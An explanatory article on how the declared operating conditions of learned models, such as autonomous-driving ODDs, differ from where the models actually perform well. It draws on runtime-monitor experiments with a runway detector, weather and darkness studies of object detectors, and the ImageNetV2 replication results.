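# Declared Operating Envelopes and the Regions Where Learned Models Actually Work

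## What is a declared operating envelope, and what is a model's competence region?

A declared operating envelope is a list of conditions, described in ordinary terms, under which the makers of a learned model intend people to use it. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. Nobody can tell where such a program works just by inspecting it, so its makers state where they intend it to work, and regulators, buyers and operators plan around that statement. The envelope for a model that sorts chest X-rays might cover adults scanned standing upright on machines from two named manufacturers. The envelope for a model that predicts how well a compound dissolves in water might cover small uncharged organic molecules and exclude salts and metals. Each describable condition, such as patient age, scanner model or chemical class,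 is an attribute, and one combination of attribute values is a cell.

A model's competence region is the set of inputs on which it performs well. This region is not guaranteed to match the declared operating envelope, which states the conditions in which people intend the model to operate.

Operating envelopes are most developed in driving, where engineers, like those in aviation, call them operational design domains (ODDs). The usual definition comes from *J3016* (2021), SAE International's taxonomy of driving automation. It defines an ODD as the set of operating conditions for which designers built a particular driving system or feature. These conditions can limit place, weather or time of day, and can require some feature of the road or traffic to be present or absent. One example in *J3016* is a vehicle for use only on a mapped military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. The definition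 depends on what the designers intended and sets no level of performance that the system has to reach under those conditions.

A real operating envelope can be very wide. The robotaxi company Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with California regulators, covers every type of road, every speed limit, every hour of the day and "all rain, fog, and other conditions" within a mapped area. The only weather exclusion is driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the roadway. Waymo keeps the right to tighten these limits at certain hours, near certain road features or in certain weather. It also writes that its technology has proved highly transferable to new places, but that it validates the system thoroughly before driving without a human in any new area. The map's boundary therefore marks where Waymo has done its checks and has state permission.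 If Waymo's own account of transfer is right, its cars would also drive well on many streets outside that boundary.

Regulators increasingly build on these lists. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation requires manufacturers to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment, here the envelope.

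### Three sets of inputs

A declared operating envelope defines a set E, which contains every possible input that meets the envelope's listed conditions. For an image classifier, E is a set of images. People write envelopes in terms of things like weather and roads, but the model receives arrays of numbers, so the conditions have to be translated into a set of inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats the operational design domain (ODD) as the set of all images that comply with it. An engineer can check compliance from records that accompany the image, such as an aircraft's position and angle, or from properties of the image itself, such as its brightness.

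Another set, T, contains the inputs that resemble the model's training examples. Researchers call everything outside T out-of-distribution, or OOD. How similar an input must be to belong to T is a matter of choice. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by brightening small photographs of animals and vehicles in steps. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of the images at the lowest setting, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at the next three. These figures don't determine the step at which the photographs stop resembling the training set. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training examples themselves indisputably belong to T.

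E and T can differ a lot even when the same people control both. Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD for a runway detector and found that only about 64% of the training images in an existing dataset fell inside it. They discarded the rest before training.

The last set is the model scope, which Guérin and colleagues define as exactly those inputs on which the model is correct. Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and Ω(x) for the true answer. Then the scope of f is

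S(f) = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

The definition also works for a model that predicts a quantity, such as a solubility, if "correct" means within a tolerance that suits the use, such as half a unit. Requiring exact equality would leave the scope almost empty.

The definition of a scope, S(f), doesn't use any human description of the inputs, so a scope may contain a foggy photograph and leave out a clearer one of the same street. Each scope also belongs to a single trained model, f. If the architecture changes, or the same architecture is retrained and ends up with different weights, the new model will probably get some inputs wrong that the old one got right, and some right that the old one got wrong, even if it is better on average.

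Envelopes do not move in this way. ASAM, a standards association for automotive testing, asks that an ODD definition stay valid throughout a vehicle's lifetime. Apart from the geographic areas, Waymo's descriptions have not changed since an application that California approved in March 2025, and the company uses the same ones for two different vehicles. Any retraining in that period would have shifted the model scope without changing the descriptions.

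No one has ever observed a model scope. To draw one, an engineer would need the correct output and the model's output for every possible input, so Dario and colleagues call the definition "purely theoretical". The definition is still useful because it specifies exactly what people want an envelope to approximate.

### Competence on one input and competence on average

When people claim that a model works in some conditions, they rarely mean that it is correct on every input there. They mean that it is correct often enough. This is a statistical notion of competence, and it needs more ingredients than the model scope does: a group of inputs, a mix (how frequently each kind of input in the group turns up) and a limit on the error rate. If P is the mix and ε the limit, the model is competent on that group when

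Probability that f(x) ≠ Ω(x), for x drawn from P, is at most ε.

Guérin and colleagues describe a version of this as the less ambiguous way to talk about unfamiliar data. A set of images counts as OOD for a model when the model's accuracy on the set falls below a threshold the user has fixed. They add that this definition applies only to sets, not to single images.

Whether a model works within its declared envelope can depend on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time on dry roads by day and 80% of the time on wet roads at night, and the declared envelope includes both. In a town where 95% of driving is on dry roads by day and the rest is on wet roads at night, its overall accuracy is 98.05%. In a town where the two conditions are equally common, it is 89.5%. If the limit on errors is 5%, the same detector with the same model scope passes in the first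 town and fails in the second. Operators in the two towns could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model works in the envelope, and both be correct.

Confusing a model's average accuracy over a cell with its correctness on a single input leads to mistakes in both directions. A good average doesn't justify trusting the answer on any one image in the cell, and a radiologist or a braking system has to act on individual images. A system that refuses the whole cell because the average is poor will refuse many correct answers. Papers easily slip from one notion to the other. Dario and colleagues, for example, describe the model scope at one point as the inputs on which a model is "acceptably accurate" and at another as the inputs on which it is correct. Only the first description requires a group of inputs and a threshold.

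A tester can estimate only the statistical notion, by labelling a sample of inputs and counting errors, so evidence about an envelope is nearly always statistical. Such evidence doesn't show which inputs the model handles badly unless the tester has divided the sample finely enough to find out.

### Errors inside the envelope and correct answers outside it

The envelope and the model scope can come apart in two ways. A model can be wrong on an input that meets every declared condition, and it can be right on an input that violates one. Imagine a runtime monitor, which is a component that accepts or rejects each input or output while the model is in use, and suppose that it enforces the declared envelope perfectly. Errors inside the envelope are the ones it lets through:

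Missed errors = probability that x is in E but not in S(f)

Correct answers outside the envelope are what the system gives up for the sake of the rule:

Availability cost = probability that x is in S(f) but not in E

Missed errors are a safety problem. A large loss of availability, which usually seems only inconvenient, also indicates that the stated boundary is not where the model's ability ends. According to CEDR, the association of European road directors, road authorities typically do not know what automated driving systems can actually do, and people regularly overestimate or underestimate those abilities from the little information that is public.

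*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) shows these regions in a diagram. The largest region, W, is everything the system could encounter. Inside W is C, the ODD, and inside C is M, the part of the ODD that the trained model covers. The part of C outside M, coloured grey, exists because the training data were insufficient or faulty. Holes within M, labelled B, exist because learning went wrong or was insufficient. Everything outside C is pink. For a car with no limits on where it can drive, C equals W, so there is no pink region.

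The example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign falls in the pink area. A rare European sign with few training images may fall in the grey area. A sign that was in the training data may still fall in B, because the developers tuned training for the best overall score and the resulting model missed that sign. The table lists these cases alongside the three sets of inputs and adds some related cases that the example leaves out.

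| Input to a European sign detector | Meets the declared conditions (E) | Resembles the training data (T) | Correct answer (S) | Region in the York drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sign, read correctly | yes | yes | yes | M, outside the holes |
| Sign from the training data that the model failed to learn | yes | yes | no | B |
| Rare sign, misread | yes | no | no | grey |
| Rare sign, read correctly all the same | yes | no | yes | grey |
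| Chinese sign, misread | no | no | no | pink |
| Chinese stop sign, read correctly as a stop sign | no | no | yes | pink |

The York regions group inputs by the cause of the problem, so the grey and pink areas each contain both correct and incorrect answers. This helps a safety engineer decide whether to collect more data or change the training, but it leaves the diagram without a region for correct answers outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues deliberately omit that region too. They accept that a model can generalise beyond the ODD, but they draw the model scope entirely inside it because they think nobody should give the model inputs from outside it.

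This convention is reasonable as engineering practice, but it leaves out one of the two ways in which envelopes and models can differ. Guérin and colleagues' diagram includes both kinds of mismatch, but between the model scope and the training data (S and T), so it does not settle anything about the declared list either. Their case for taking the mismatch seriously rests partly on experiments. In most of their tests, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have missed some of the model's errors. They also note that a model cannot be right outside the boundary when the true answer is not among the labels it can output, as when someone shows a frog to a classifier of cats and dogs.

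### Starting from the list or starting from the model

If the envelope and the competence region differ, one response is to stop using the envelope as the main guide for testing. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a short position paper also from York, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that relying too heavily on a human-centred operating domain when testing a system produces false confidence and hides safety problems.

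Their argument begins with ordinary machinery. Engineers design a physical component for a range of temperatures, a simple sensor detects when the temperature leaves that range, and the human operator understands the environment much as the designers did. Under those conditions, a list of operating limits works. With machine learning, that shared understanding disappears, because engineers think of the domain as roads, markings and weather, while the model has a structure in numerical data. Fog and rain are hard for people, but Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that they pose the same challenge for an image classifier. Guérin and colleagues make a similar point about images that human annotators find odd. On this view, more detailed envelopes, wider testing and even more training data will "plug a few more holes", at a cost that may be disproportionate, without removing the underlying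 mismatch.

They propose instead to use the human-defined domain to design the model, then test the trained model to find its actual operating domain. Engineers use the gaps between the two to revise the description, and decide for each gap whether another part of the system can compensate. They would retrain only when a gap is dangerous and nothing else can cover it, partly because each retraining may shift the actual domain and force them to redo the safety analysis.

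The paper reports no experiment. Its examples are a picture of street art that an object detector labelled as a bus, and the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, whom an automated test car kept reclassifying as she pushed her bicycle. These show that models fail in ways people do not expect, but not how often such failures fall inside a well-written envelope, or how many a better list would have caught. Ryan and McDermid also write that they are unsure how feasible the interrogation would be. Much of the difficulty is in translating the findings into terms a safety engineer can use. The proposal is therefore less of a break with lists than it first appears, because its output is also a description in human words, though its boundaries are based on the model's behaviour rather than the designers' expectations.

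The people who write the ODD standards would say that a list is valuable because others can check it. ISO (2023) published a hierarchical taxonomy of operating conditions so that manufacturers describe the same things in the same way. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a format that both people and computers can process, in April 2025. Under the concept document that preceded it, someone writing an ODD can define heavy rain as a rainfall rate above 5 mm per hour with droplets larger than 1 mm, and can mark each condition as suitable or unsuitable. Every situation, including uncertain ones, must then be classified as inside or outside the ODD. In one toy example from that document, rain has four values, wind three and road type two, which makes 24 combinations that a tester can count and cover one by one.

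A sharp boundary of this sort has practical uses that an unknown model scope cannot have. A vehicle can only carry out a fallback manoeuvre on leaving its ODD if there is a definite point at which it has left. A regulator can compare two versions of an envelope and see what the manufacturer added. Monitors that check explicit rules are also, as Dario and colleagues observe, ones that engineers can verify and certify. Should testing go badly, the remedy is simple: guidance in the University of York's *Defining the operating environment* is that further restrictions may be necessary where developers cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions they first defined. (York is thus home to both sides of this disagreement.)

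ASAM's concept document acknowledges that no ODD will cover every attribute of the real world, and that completeness only makes sense relative to a chosen taxonomy. However, it describes an ODD inconsistently. The introduction presents it as the environment in which a vehicle can drive safely, while a later passage presents it as the capability that the makers intend. A reader who takes the first description literally assumes that the envelope and the competence region match, a match that testing was supposed to establish. ISO's standard does not resolve this, since the scope text of its final draft, ISO (2022), excludes both the basic test procedures for the attributes and the monitoring of them.

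The disagreement is about whether a model's errors are concentrated in cells that the envelope's attributes can define. If a detector fails mostly in dense fog, a tester who measures each cell will find the failures, and the manufacturer can make the envelope safer by removing dense fog. But suppose the failures depend on a hidden factor, one that affects the model's accuracy but is not among the envelope's attributes, such as the texture of the road surface or the way a particular camera compresses its images. Removing fog would then exclude many inputs that the model handles well, and the errors would continue in clear weather.

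## How well do listed conditions predict where a model fails?

If a declared envelope tracks a model's competence, the model should make many more errors outside the envelope than inside it. Testing this requires enforcing an envelope on a real model and counting the errors on each side. Dario and colleagues did nearly all of this work with their runway detector, which finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

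### A landing cone and a runway detector

The envelope has four conditions. The runway has distinctive markings, it is fully visible, the aircraft is on the approach to only one runway, and the landing takes place in clear daylight without fog, rain or other bad weather. "On the approach" means inside a cone where the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and within 4 degrees of the centreline. Its roll and yaw must also stay within 10 degrees, and its nose must be between level and 8 degrees down.

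The images come from LARD, a public dataset of runway approaches rendered from satellite imagery. Of the 7,868 training images inside the cone (the 64% mentioned earlier), Dario and colleagues used 6,410 to train YOLOv5-n, a small version of a common object detector, and kept the other 1,458 for validation. The test set had 2,212 images, some outside the cone, of 79 runways that were not in the training data.

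They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew any box that didn't match it. By this measure the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. They then put three simple monitors around it:

- The stated-conditions monitor rejects an image if the aircraft's recorded position or angle is outside the cone.
- The image-statistics monitor rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges is extreme compared with the training images.
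- The internal-features monitor looks at values near the detector's output and rejects a prediction when they are unlike those that accompanied correct detections in training.

The paper gives each monitor's availability cost, along with the errors it caught and missed as shares of all images. The other columns below are not in the paper but are calculated from those figures. For example, the stated-conditions monitor rejected 4.6% of all images correctly and 15.9% wrongly, so 22.4% of its rejections were correct (4.6 / 20.5).

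| Monitor | Images rejected | Error rate among rejected | Error rate among accepted | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% | 0% |
| Stated conditions | 20.5% | 22.4% | 19.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 15.0% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 37.7% | 18.1% | 6.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 23.8% | 17.7% | 31.1% |

The envelope hardly predicted the errors. The cone check rejected 20.5% of images and caught 22.8% of the errors, while rejecting the same share at random would catch about 20.5%. With only about 450 rejected images, chance could produce a gap of that size. The setup even favoured the envelope, because the detector had trained only on images from inside the cone.

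The image statistics did no better. The internal features did better, but they describe how the model responds to an image rather than the conditions of the landing. A later section covers detectors based on such features.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other, because the errors they catch together nearly equal the sum of what each catches alone. But monitors that rejected different images at random would also catch different errors and show much the same pattern. The cone and the image statistics together rejected 34.9% of images and caught 36.6% of the errors, only slightly more than expected from rejecting the same share of images at random.

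A second experiment used test images damaged in five ways, each at three strengths, and left the position records unchanged. The cone check cannot detect such damage. At the highest strength, the detector's error rate was 29.3% with artificial fog, 40.7% with a frosted blur, 60.5% with added brightness, 61.6% with a defocus blur and 81.6% with random noise. Fog, which the envelope explicitly excludes, did the least harm, although the strength settings are not comparable across types of damage.

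The image-statistics monitor was far more useful here. Under the strongest noise, brightness and defocus blur, it caught every error by rejecting every image, which also discarded correct answers on 18.4%, 39.5% and 38.4% of images respectively. In the strongest fog, it caught nearly all the errors but also rejected correct answers on 66.6% of all images. With medium-strength frosted blur, the detector was wrong more often on the images the monitor accepted (40.6%) than on those it rejected (30.9%). The internal-features monitor mostly failed on damaged images. In the strongest noise, it caught errors on 4.7% of images and missed them on 76.9%. Dario and colleagues argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable for damage that is rare in practice.

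This is one experiment with a very small model and synthetic images. A box had to overlap the true one by 70% (shared area over combined area) to count as correct, where 50% is usual, which means some of the "errors" are boxes that were on the runway but fitted it loosely. The dataset has no weather records, so the monitor checked only the cone. The rejected images still show an aircraft approaching a runway, so the result can't be extended to conditions much further from the boundary.

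The shape of the cone is also a choice. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) write in *LARD 2.0*, a new version of the dataset from its makers, that the first version's sampling produced unrealistic landings, which made it hard to assess how models would do in real operation. Their new cone allows up to 24 degrees of yaw on the outer part of the approach, where Dario and colleagues allow 10, but narrows the sideways limit from 4 degrees to 3. An aircraft there pointing 15 degrees away from the runway's heading is therefore inside the new envelope but outside the one Dario and colleagues use. Bougacha and colleagues also add a tolerance band around the cone, but they still assume ideal weather. Different image sources place the same runway a few metres apart, which can push a pose across the cone's boundary.

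### Weather and darkness

The case for listing a condition is clearest when the physics is simple and the requirement is known. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri start from the UN rule on automated lane keeping, which they read as requiring a car at 130 km/h to detect things at least 150 metres ahead. In a driving simulator, a camera had a range of 204.8 metres by day and 135.0 metres at night. Adding a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, raised the night range to 193.4 metres. They conclude that the envelope of the camera-only car must exclude night driving at that speed. Because "night" is acceptable for one set of sensors and not for another, the list has to be written for particular hardware. These ranges come from a single simulated scene, though, and a detector can fail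 on objects well within range.

Night is also the condition that most reliably predicts poor performance in trained detectors. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They scored each detector by mAP50, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. The table gives the loss relative to clear-weather images, as a range across the five detectors. Mahin and colleagues record any improvement as zero.

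| Condition | All classes | Cars | Buses | Trucks | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% | 0–11% | 0% | 0–12% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 6–15% | 51–68% | 2–39% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 0% | 45–66% | 24–40% | 1–11% |
| Night | 50–63% | 22–34% | 77–88% | 73–91% | 35–49% |

A single envelope entry for "adverse weather" would group fog, which barely lowered these detectors' scores, with rain, which lowered them by up to a third. The effect varied as much by object type as by weather. Snow had almost no effect on detecting cars but roughly halved the score for buses, so whether a detector "works in snow" depends on what it has to find.

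Mahin and colleagues took their clear images from one dataset (BDD100K) and their adverse images from another (ACDC), so any other difference between the datasets gets counted as an effect of the environment. Their design therefore doesn't fully isolate that effect, although they say it does. One detector's score for buses rose from 0.54 in clear weather to 0.66 in fog, and fog is unlikely to make buses easier to see. The fog images contain just 23 buses, which may have been large or close to the camera. The night images contain only 22 trucks, so the alarming figures for trucks at night are rough as well.

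In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) provide better evidence on darkness, using day and night images from the same dataset. A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score and discards boxes that score below a threshold its operators choose. Taylor and colleagues set the threshold using clear-day images so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects. At night, with the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36%. Lower thresholds, set separately for night conditions, brought the misses back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. A braking system could not use such a detector, so its maker would have good reason to exclude night.

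The findings on fog conflict. On a separate set of bad-weather photographs, Taylor and colleagues found that one threshold for all weathers kept within the 20% limit except in fog, where the detector missed 25.1%. Fog barely affected the detectors in the other study. The two studies used different detectors, pictures and measures (misses at a fixed threshold against a score that averages over thresholds), and the fog may also have differed in density. Listing "no fog" as a condition would be useful for Taylor and colleagues' detector but would do little for the others. It would also be hard to enforce, since Taylor and colleagues could not reliably identify fog from the camera alone.

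Sometimes a model even performs better as a condition expected to harm it becomes more severe. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five LiDAR car detectors, trained on clear-weather data, on scans from snowstorms in northern Michigan. Average precision, their measure of detection quality, rose as the snowfall got heavier. The falling snow did do harm, since filtering the flakes out of the scans improved the scores by 6.72% on average, but the upward trend remained after filtering. The trend also appeared, less smoothly, in a second dataset from a different sensor, for which they retrained the detectors.

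Yang and Bos found that the main factors separating the cars that detectors found from those they missed were the number of laser points that landed on the car and its distance. Snowfall intensity had negligible importance. They suggest that snow lying on a car adds surface and scatters the laser light more evenly, so that more of it returns to the sensor, but they haven't yet tested this physically. They advise against judging detectors by broad bins of weather severity. Heavy snow is still unsafe to drive in because tyres lose their grip, so a manufacturer may have good reasons to exclude it that are unrelated to the learned model. Envelopes don't normally separate those reasons from ones that concern the model.

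The ranking of conditions changes again outside driving. Darkness was the best predictor on the road but a secondary factor in *Why Domain Matters*, a 2026 study of underwater object detection. The study reports that poor visibility was a major source of errors, while the gap between bright and dark images was only 4 to 5 points.

### Attributes of the object

Weather and light describe a whole scene, but a detector finds or misses individual objects in it. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested attributes of individual objects. They listed attributes a safety expert might include in an ODD, including a pedestrian's age, clothing colour, skin colour and occlusion (how much of the person something else hides). Image datasets seldom record these attributes, so they used CLIP, a model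 that matches pictures with text, to produce most of the labels. They then searched all single attributes and pairs for groups on which the tested model did especially badly. To account for CLIP's mistakes, they checked 60 samples per attribute by hand and corrected the error rates accordingly.

A general image classifier recognised a "person" in 94.4% of 202,599 celebrity portraits. It was wrong on 69% of the portraits that the dataset's human-made labels mark as women wearing hats, often answering "artifact" instead. People in hats who were not bald made up 4.8% of the images and, going by the published counts, about 38% of the errors. By comparison, the runway cone excluded 20.5% of the images to catch 22.8% of the errors. A describable attribute can therefore predict failure very well if it is the right one.

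On a driving dataset, a pedestrian detector missed about 6% of people overall and 22% in its worst group, which held 14% of the pedestrians. On another dataset, a model for city streets missed 1.5% overall and 10.5% in a group that held 9%. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the descriptions of these two models' weak groups, and age recurred in those for a railway model.

These numbers probably overstate how well listed conditions predict failure. The search picks the worst groups after seeing the errors, while someone writing an envelope has to name the conditions beforehand. The correction can also overshoot. For beardless people in hats, it gave an error rate of 69%, when the true rate was 51%. Some of the labels were also poor, and only about 42% of the railway pedestrians that CLIP labelled young were young. Gannamaneni and colleagues also removed pedestrians who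 occupied few pixels, partly because size can affect performance so strongly that it would have hidden the effects of everything else in the search. A person's apparent size may therefore predict a miss better than any of the attributes they reported.

Attributes like these can also be hard to use as operating limits, even when they predict errors well. An operator can keep a car parked at night but can't restrict it to streets where pedestrians wear bright clothes and never step out from behind a van. The makers can collect more training images of the weak group or add another sensor, but the failures stay inside the envelope until such a fix works. Gannamaneni and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can find weaknesses only along the dimensions they list, and that every approach based on an ODD suffers when that list is incomplete.

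## How far does accuracy fall when a test set is rebuilt to the same description?

A tester can check how much a list of conditions leaves out by collecting new inputs under the same stated conditions and rescoring the same models. If the description covers everything that affects accuracy, the scores should match, apart from chance. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for two of the most widely used image classification benchmarks. Every model they tried scored lower on the new images.

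### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. They paid students to pick out suitable ones, then checked the students' choices and removed near-copies. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use has 1,000 classes. Its makers searched for candidate photographs on sites such as Flickr and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to mark those that showed the right object.

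Recht and colleagues repeated both procedures. For CIFAR-10, they traced each image back to its keyword in Tiny Images and kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset. The keywords matter because a class can contain an unexpected mix of images. The most common keyword under "airplane", for example, is "stealth bomber". One member of the team took the student's role and chose from the unused pictures by following the original instructions, and another took the researcher's role and removed doubtful choices. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images in nearly the same keyword proportions as the old one. For ImageNet, they gathered Flickr photographs uploaded in roughly the original period, gave Mechanical Turk workers a task closely modelled on the original, and picked ten photographs per class to make ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000.

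They then scored models spanning about a decade of research. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNetV2. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 → 14 |
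| Random features (older method) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| PNASNet | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

With five guesses allowed per photograph, the best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 96% on the original test set to 90% on the rebuilt one. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition scored about 90% on the original images, so Recht and colleagues describe the loss as equivalent to about five years of progress.

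The ranking of the models barely changed. A model's accuracy on the old test set predicts its accuracy on the new one through a straight line:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152, the ImageNet line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, and the measured accuracy was 67.0%. Both slopes are greater than 1, so each point gained on the old test set comes with more than a point on the new one, and more accurate models have smaller drops.

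### Where the drop comes from

To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues treat each test set as a random sample from a much larger supply of photographs, its source. The new source resembles the old one as closely as the team could manage, but may differ from it. The drop in accuracy then splits into three parts, given here for accuracy where the paper uses error rates:

- Adaptivity gap = accuracy on the old test set − accuracy on the old source
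- Distribution gap = accuracy on the old source − accuracy on the new source
- Generalization gap = accuracy on the new source − accuracy on the new test set

Adding the gaps together cancels the middle terms and leaves the drop in accuracy. Nobody can measure accuracy on either source, so the team had to estimate the size of each gap by argument.

The generalization gap is the part of the drop that comes from chance in which images were sampled. With 10,000 images, this sampling error is at most about 1 point either way at 95% confidence, and about 2 points at 99.99%, so it can't explain an 11-point drop.

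An adaptivity gap would arise if years of tuning against the same test images had produced models that suit those images in particular. Tuning on the test set is still common, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). If this were the main cause of the drop in accuracy, the newest models should lose the most, since they follow the most years of tuning, but they lose the least. Recht and colleagues admit that every model could still have an adaptivity gap of the same size, which would leave the ranking intact. Their leading explanation is the distribution gap, meaning that the new photographs are slightly harder despite the care taken to match them to the originals.

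The difference between the old and new test sets is hard to identify, at least on CIFAR-10. A network trained to tell old test images from new ones was right at best 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Retuning a model's training settings raised its accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to only 85.8%. Adding half of the new images to the training data helped by at most half a point. Nine graduate students labelled the hardest images from both sets without knowing which set each came from, and on average they scored 0.8 points higher on the new ones. These checks are small (the network test used 3,200 images, and the students labelled 115 from the new set), but they suggest that the two sets look alike to people and that the models are responding to a subtler difference.

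Recht and colleagues sketch a simple model of how that could happen. Every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill, s. The chance that the classifier gets an image of difficulty d right is Φ(s − d), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the classifier's accuracy on that set is

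Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Raising μ while σ stays fixed lowers the number inside Φ by the same amount for every classifier. The ranking stays the same, but weaker classifiers lose more points because they sit on a steeper part of the curve. The published CIFAR-10 scores fit this well. Subtracting 0.45 takes the best classifier from 98.4% to 95.5%, exactly as measured, and the random-features method from 85.6% to 73.0%, against a measured 73.1%. Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Still, it shows that the slope of 1.69 need not mean that better classifiers are more robust to change, since the difficulty may have increased equally for all of them.

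### Selection frequency

The most informative experiment concerns the step where people choose the photographs. For ImageNetV2, each Mechanical Turk worker saw a grid of 48 pictures for one class and ticked the ones that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The team also included some of the original ImageNet photographs in the grids, and their average selection frequency was 0.71.

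From a single pool of candidates, Recht and colleagues then built three test sets that differed only in how they used this number.

| How they chose ten photographs per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the original (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
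| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs of the same 1,000 classes, yet average accuracy is about 14 points lower on the hardest set than on the easiest. That gap is larger than the one between the best and worst convolutional networks tested that came after AlexNet (2012). Recht and colleagues add that they could have built an even harder set from photographs that more than half of the workers selected on average.

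This explains why the choice of photographs matters so much, but it makes the main result more puzzling. ImageNetV2 had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the original test set, so by this measure it should have been slightly easier.

### Noise in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching itself was one reason for the drop in accuracy. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a photograph as fitting its label. The Flickr candidates include many poor pictures, whereas the ImageNet photographs had already passed a quality filter. So a candidate with a measured frequency of 0.75 is more likely than an ImageNet photograph with the same measurement to be a weaker picture that scored high by chance.

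They compare it to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads each time, about one in a thousand, the coins you keep will have the same record as the rigged ones, but another ten flips would show that they are different.

A simplified version of the calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that the true frequencies in the candidate pool follow a symmetric curve centred on 0.5 (the Beta(2, 2) distribution), and that those in ImageNet follow one tilted towards higher values, Beta(3, 2). If n workers rate each picture, the rebuilt set turns out to be a blend:

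n/(n + 4) parts ImageNet-like, and 4/(n + 4) parts unfiltered candidates

About 29% of the blend is unfiltered candidates with 10 workers and 9% with 40, and adding more workers never brings the share quite to zero. The shapes of the curves are assumed for illustration, but the direction of the bias doesn't depend on them as long as the pool is worse than the original set.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers. Selection frequency averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the rebuilt set was harder to recognise after all. The researchers then estimated what models would score on ImageNetV2 if its selection frequencies were distributed like those of the original set. Reweighting by the new measurements cut the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some noise remains even with 40 workers, and correcting for it with the jackknife,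 a standard statistical method, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting a model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

The bias also appears in the data Recht and colleagues had already collected. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five workers' answers per picture, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise causes the bias. Their final estimate of a 3.6-point drop depends on the curves they chose to fit, although it changed little when they varied the number of parameters.

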